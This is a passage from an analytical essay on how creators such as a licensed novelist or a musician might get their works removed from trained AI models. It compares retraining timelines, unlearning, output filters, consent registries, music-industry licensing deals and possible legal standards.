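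Suppose a developer starts a new model every January, fixes the training data on the first day, and needs six months to train it. An author who asks to withdraw in late December waits six months, while one who asks in early January waits 18. The average wait is a year, and even the shortest is twice the three months allowed for a data protection request. The filter would be an author's only protection for most of the wait.

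Batching removal requests until the next model is trained makes removal very cheap, because the developer would have paid for that model anyway. Setting a fixed retirement date for the old model costs more, because business customers may have built products on it and will want to keep it. Without a date, a developer could leave a writer's books out of every new model and go on selling the old one for years.

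### Terms agreed before training

A creator who negotiates early can ask for better terms than any of these. If the developer agrees to put her works in a detachable module, or to train on them last and save the weights from just before, it can later remove them exactly, unless other copies got into the rest of the training data. This leaves the developer with a slightly weaker model or more to store, so it might offer her a lower fee. Achille and colleagues want developers to explain to creators how their data affects a model, so that creators can use that knowledge when writing their licences. Hutson and colleagues want regulators to publish guidance encouraging "ready-to-forget" designs.

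The music deals of 2025 and 2026 mostly regulate how artists join. The publisher Kobalt's opt-in agreement with the audio company ElevenLabs splits royalties about equally between songwriting and recordings. Kobalt's terms improve automatically if a record company negotiates better ones, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Kobalt’s AI deal with Suno rival ElevenLabs guarantees publishing ‘parity’*. The Next Web's *ElevenLabs signs its first major-label deal* reports that Universal's multi-year licence to ElevenLabs covers remixes and mashups of tracks by artists who choose to take part. Artists who distribute through Believe or TuneCore can opt in to Suno's models, and Music Week's *Suno rolls out new generation of AI music models* quotes a promise that they will benefit from Suno's "training protections".

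Promises of protection leave unclear what happens to v6 if a singer opts in this year and out the next. The companies have publicised how artists join and, more vaguely, how they get paid, but have said much less about how they would remove an artist's music from a trained model. The HarperCollins licence for books is also unclear about what happens to the finished model after three years. The Bookseller's *HarperCollins and AI a brain training deal to watch closely* expected other publishers to follow the first deal's pattern, which would spread the unclear term along with the fee.

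Moonvalley, which trains video generators on licensed footage, has said it intends to let creators request the removal of their content from its models. Its *Copyright Policy* describes a takedown process for generated pictures and videos that show someone's likeness. This process removes the generated output but does not change the model.

Creators who never sign anything can still use opt-out tools. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026), a Sony AI paper, compares ten ways of stating such a preference. The three oldest, including robots.txt, can keep crawlers away but have no setting specifically for AI. Newer ones, such as Cloudflare's Content Signals, let a website treat training and AI outputs separately. All of them address future crawlers, which may ignore them. Researchers found that CommonPool, a dataset for training image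 models, contains hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices.

### Copies that a later promise can't reach

The developer can make promises only about models it controls. If it has released the weights, anyone who downloaded them can keep them. The developer can publish a new version without the novelist's books, and CNIL suggests requiring users by contract to switch to it and encouraging everyone else to delete the old one. A company with a contract might comply, but the developer can't enforce anything against a stranger who has already downloaded the file.

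Models fine-tuned from the original start with its weights, so they inherit the influence of an author's books and possibly some memorised passages. The companies that own these models would have to do their own removal, usually without access to the original training data. The original developer can reduce the problem by listing the companies it has supplied and writing to them, but the author would have no contract with them.

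Other developers may also have trained their models on text the original model produced. Hutiri and colleagues argue that by the second or third generation, nobody can trace the people whose work made that text possible.

Achille and colleagues propose much the same process as a remedy, which they call dataset emulation. A developer trains one model on the protected works and uses it to generate new material that is deliberately unlike any of them. The developer then trains a second model only on the new material, which acts as a "clean room" between that model and the originals. When the researchers tried this with pictures of flowers, a classifier trained on the generated pictures was right 52% of the time, compared with 96% for one trained on the real pictures. Even if the quality improved, the method would help only creators who object to copies. It passes on what the first model learned,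 which is what the novelist wants removed.

### Payment, and permission for each use

Music companies increasingly present payment as the answer. In Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters set to grow* (2026), Warner Music CEO Robert Kyncl describes the Suno deal as the start of a new and growing source of income for artists and songwriters. Brody told Axios that Suno shares revenue with rightsholders but wouldn't disclose the terms.

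How a company divides the money matters more than the headline figure. If a developer earned $300 million a year, about what Suno was making in February 2026, and shared a fifth of it in proportion to each author's share of the training text, the novelist would receive $120 a year, because her books make up two parts in a million of that text. A flat fee at the HarperCollins rate would pay her $16,667 a year. Payment by measured influence probably wouldn't help her, since one author's work usually makes little difference to an output.

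Hutiri and colleagues would keep upfront payment for training data, but they think training alone offers rightsholders little. A song's value to listeners has little to do with its value as one training example, and once a model has learned from a catalogue, the model's owner can train later models on synthetic data without the originals. They would therefore also require permission and payment whenever a user asks for a particular artist or work. In their design, one AI agent picks out the names in a request, and a second looks them up in a registry where rightsholders have recorded what they allow. Names that aren't in the registry may not be used.

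In their example, a user asks for Adele's "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the singer Grimes. Grimes's entry allows her voice on a user's own song but not on somebody else's, so the system refuses and suggests a request that she would permit. An artist can set a time limit on her consent or revoke it, and the change applies to the next request without anyone altering the model's weights.

This suits someone with a famous name or voice. It is still output suppression, combined with paid licensing, and it leaves everything the model learned in place. A request for "a melancholy family saga" names nobody, so the registry can't match it to a creator, but any influence a lesser-known novelist's books have is on the responses to requests like that. Hutiri and colleagues concede that generic requests are difficult to handle and that well-known artists may gain most. They also have no settled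 way to resolve disagreements between co-owners of a song. Sony owns one of the largest record companies, so its researchers' proposal would suit its business, but an independent singer could use the same registry.

### What the law should accept

The technical evidence supports the view that only consent before training protects creators, since every later remedy for an ordinary model is partial or very expensive. Marino and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the EU opt-out. They assume that if a developer trains on a work in breach of an opt-out, unlearning the work doesn't cure the violation, which happened during training. Unlearning might prevent further infringement by keeping the work out of outputs, though even retraining can't guarantee that. They want EU lawmakers to settle the question and explicitly endorse unlearning where it helps. They add that developers would have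 to verify opt-outs, or anyone could send false requests to damage a model.

Requiring prior consent does nothing for people whose work is already in a model. It also doesn't address the case of the novelist, who did consent beforehand. Hutiri and colleagues object that a single yes or no before training forces creators to either permit every future use or miss out altogether.

For models that already exist, Hutson and colleagues suggest that regulators might accept "reasonable effort". A developer would comply with an erasure request if it used the best available unlearning method and the model no longer predictably produced the person's data, even if a small chance of a leak remained. If the model still produced the data, the developer would probably be in breach. This standard seems right for memorised passages, because anyone can prompt the model and check. Nobody has a comparable test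 for a work's diffuse influence on a model, so a court would be accepting the developer's attempt whether or not it worked.

A reasonable-effort standard could also reward bad planning. A company that mixed everybody's work together would only have to attempt removal, while one that built removable modules could be required to remove the work exactly. Regulators could avoid this by setting a stricter standard for models trained after a certain date, when a reasonable developer would have planned for withdrawals. CNIL already warns that as unlearning improves, developers may have to grant requests they can now refuse.

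Others think developers should delete or retrain any model that used work improperly, as the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum do. This takes away the benefit of the improper use, and nobody has to prove how much of the work remains in a model after an edit. Hutson and colleagues consider this remedy disproportionate when only a tiny part of the data is at fault, like pouring away a barrel of wine because of one drop of poison. Their objection is fair when a model would be deleted at once for one author, but weaker when it would be replaced on a schedule, now that Suno has replaced its whole product line in under a year. The largest language models may cost more to retrain than music generators, but their developers also replace them often.

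The argument for paying creators instead of giving them control is that removing one author's work makes almost no noticeable difference, while money helps the author. This is a good argument for creators whose complaint is economic, but not for those who want no part in AI on any terms. In France, authors also cannot sell their moral rights.

### Two offers to the novelist

Two years into the three-year licence, the developer could make the novelist one of two offers. In the first, it deletes her files now, filters out passages its model can reproduce, leaves her books out of the next model and retires the current one by the day the licence ends. In the second, it keeps her books in its models, continues paying her at the current rate after the third year and promises to refuse requests for writing in her name.

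| | Retirement when the licence ends | Payment to stay |
|---|---|---|
| Recited passages | Filtered now; absent from the next model if no other copies remain | Filtered, but still in the weights |
| Influence on the developer's products | Ends within a year, apart from any training on the old model's text | Continues |
| Stories that people write with the model | Continue | Continue, except those requested in her name |
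| Her income | Keeps the $50,000 | Keeps the $50,000 and earns $16,667 a year |
| Developer's cost | Finding her books and moving customers off the old model on time | $33,333 a year, half of it for the publisher |
| Models that others built on this one | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The first offer is better for her than using a statutory right of withdrawal now. Withdrawal would cost her about $33,000 on the most favourable calculation and would probably affect only the passages the model has memorised. If she waits a year, she pays nothing and her books will be out of the developer's products entirely. If the developer finalises the data for its next model in two months and trains for six, it has four months left to move its customers to the new model.

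She wrote because people were making stories she dislikes, and neither offer would stop them. A model trained without her books would write such stories about equally well. The first offer would at least let her say that her work no longer has any part in them. Before accepting it, she should get the retirement date in writing, along with a promise to train the next model from random weights, without text that the current model wrote.
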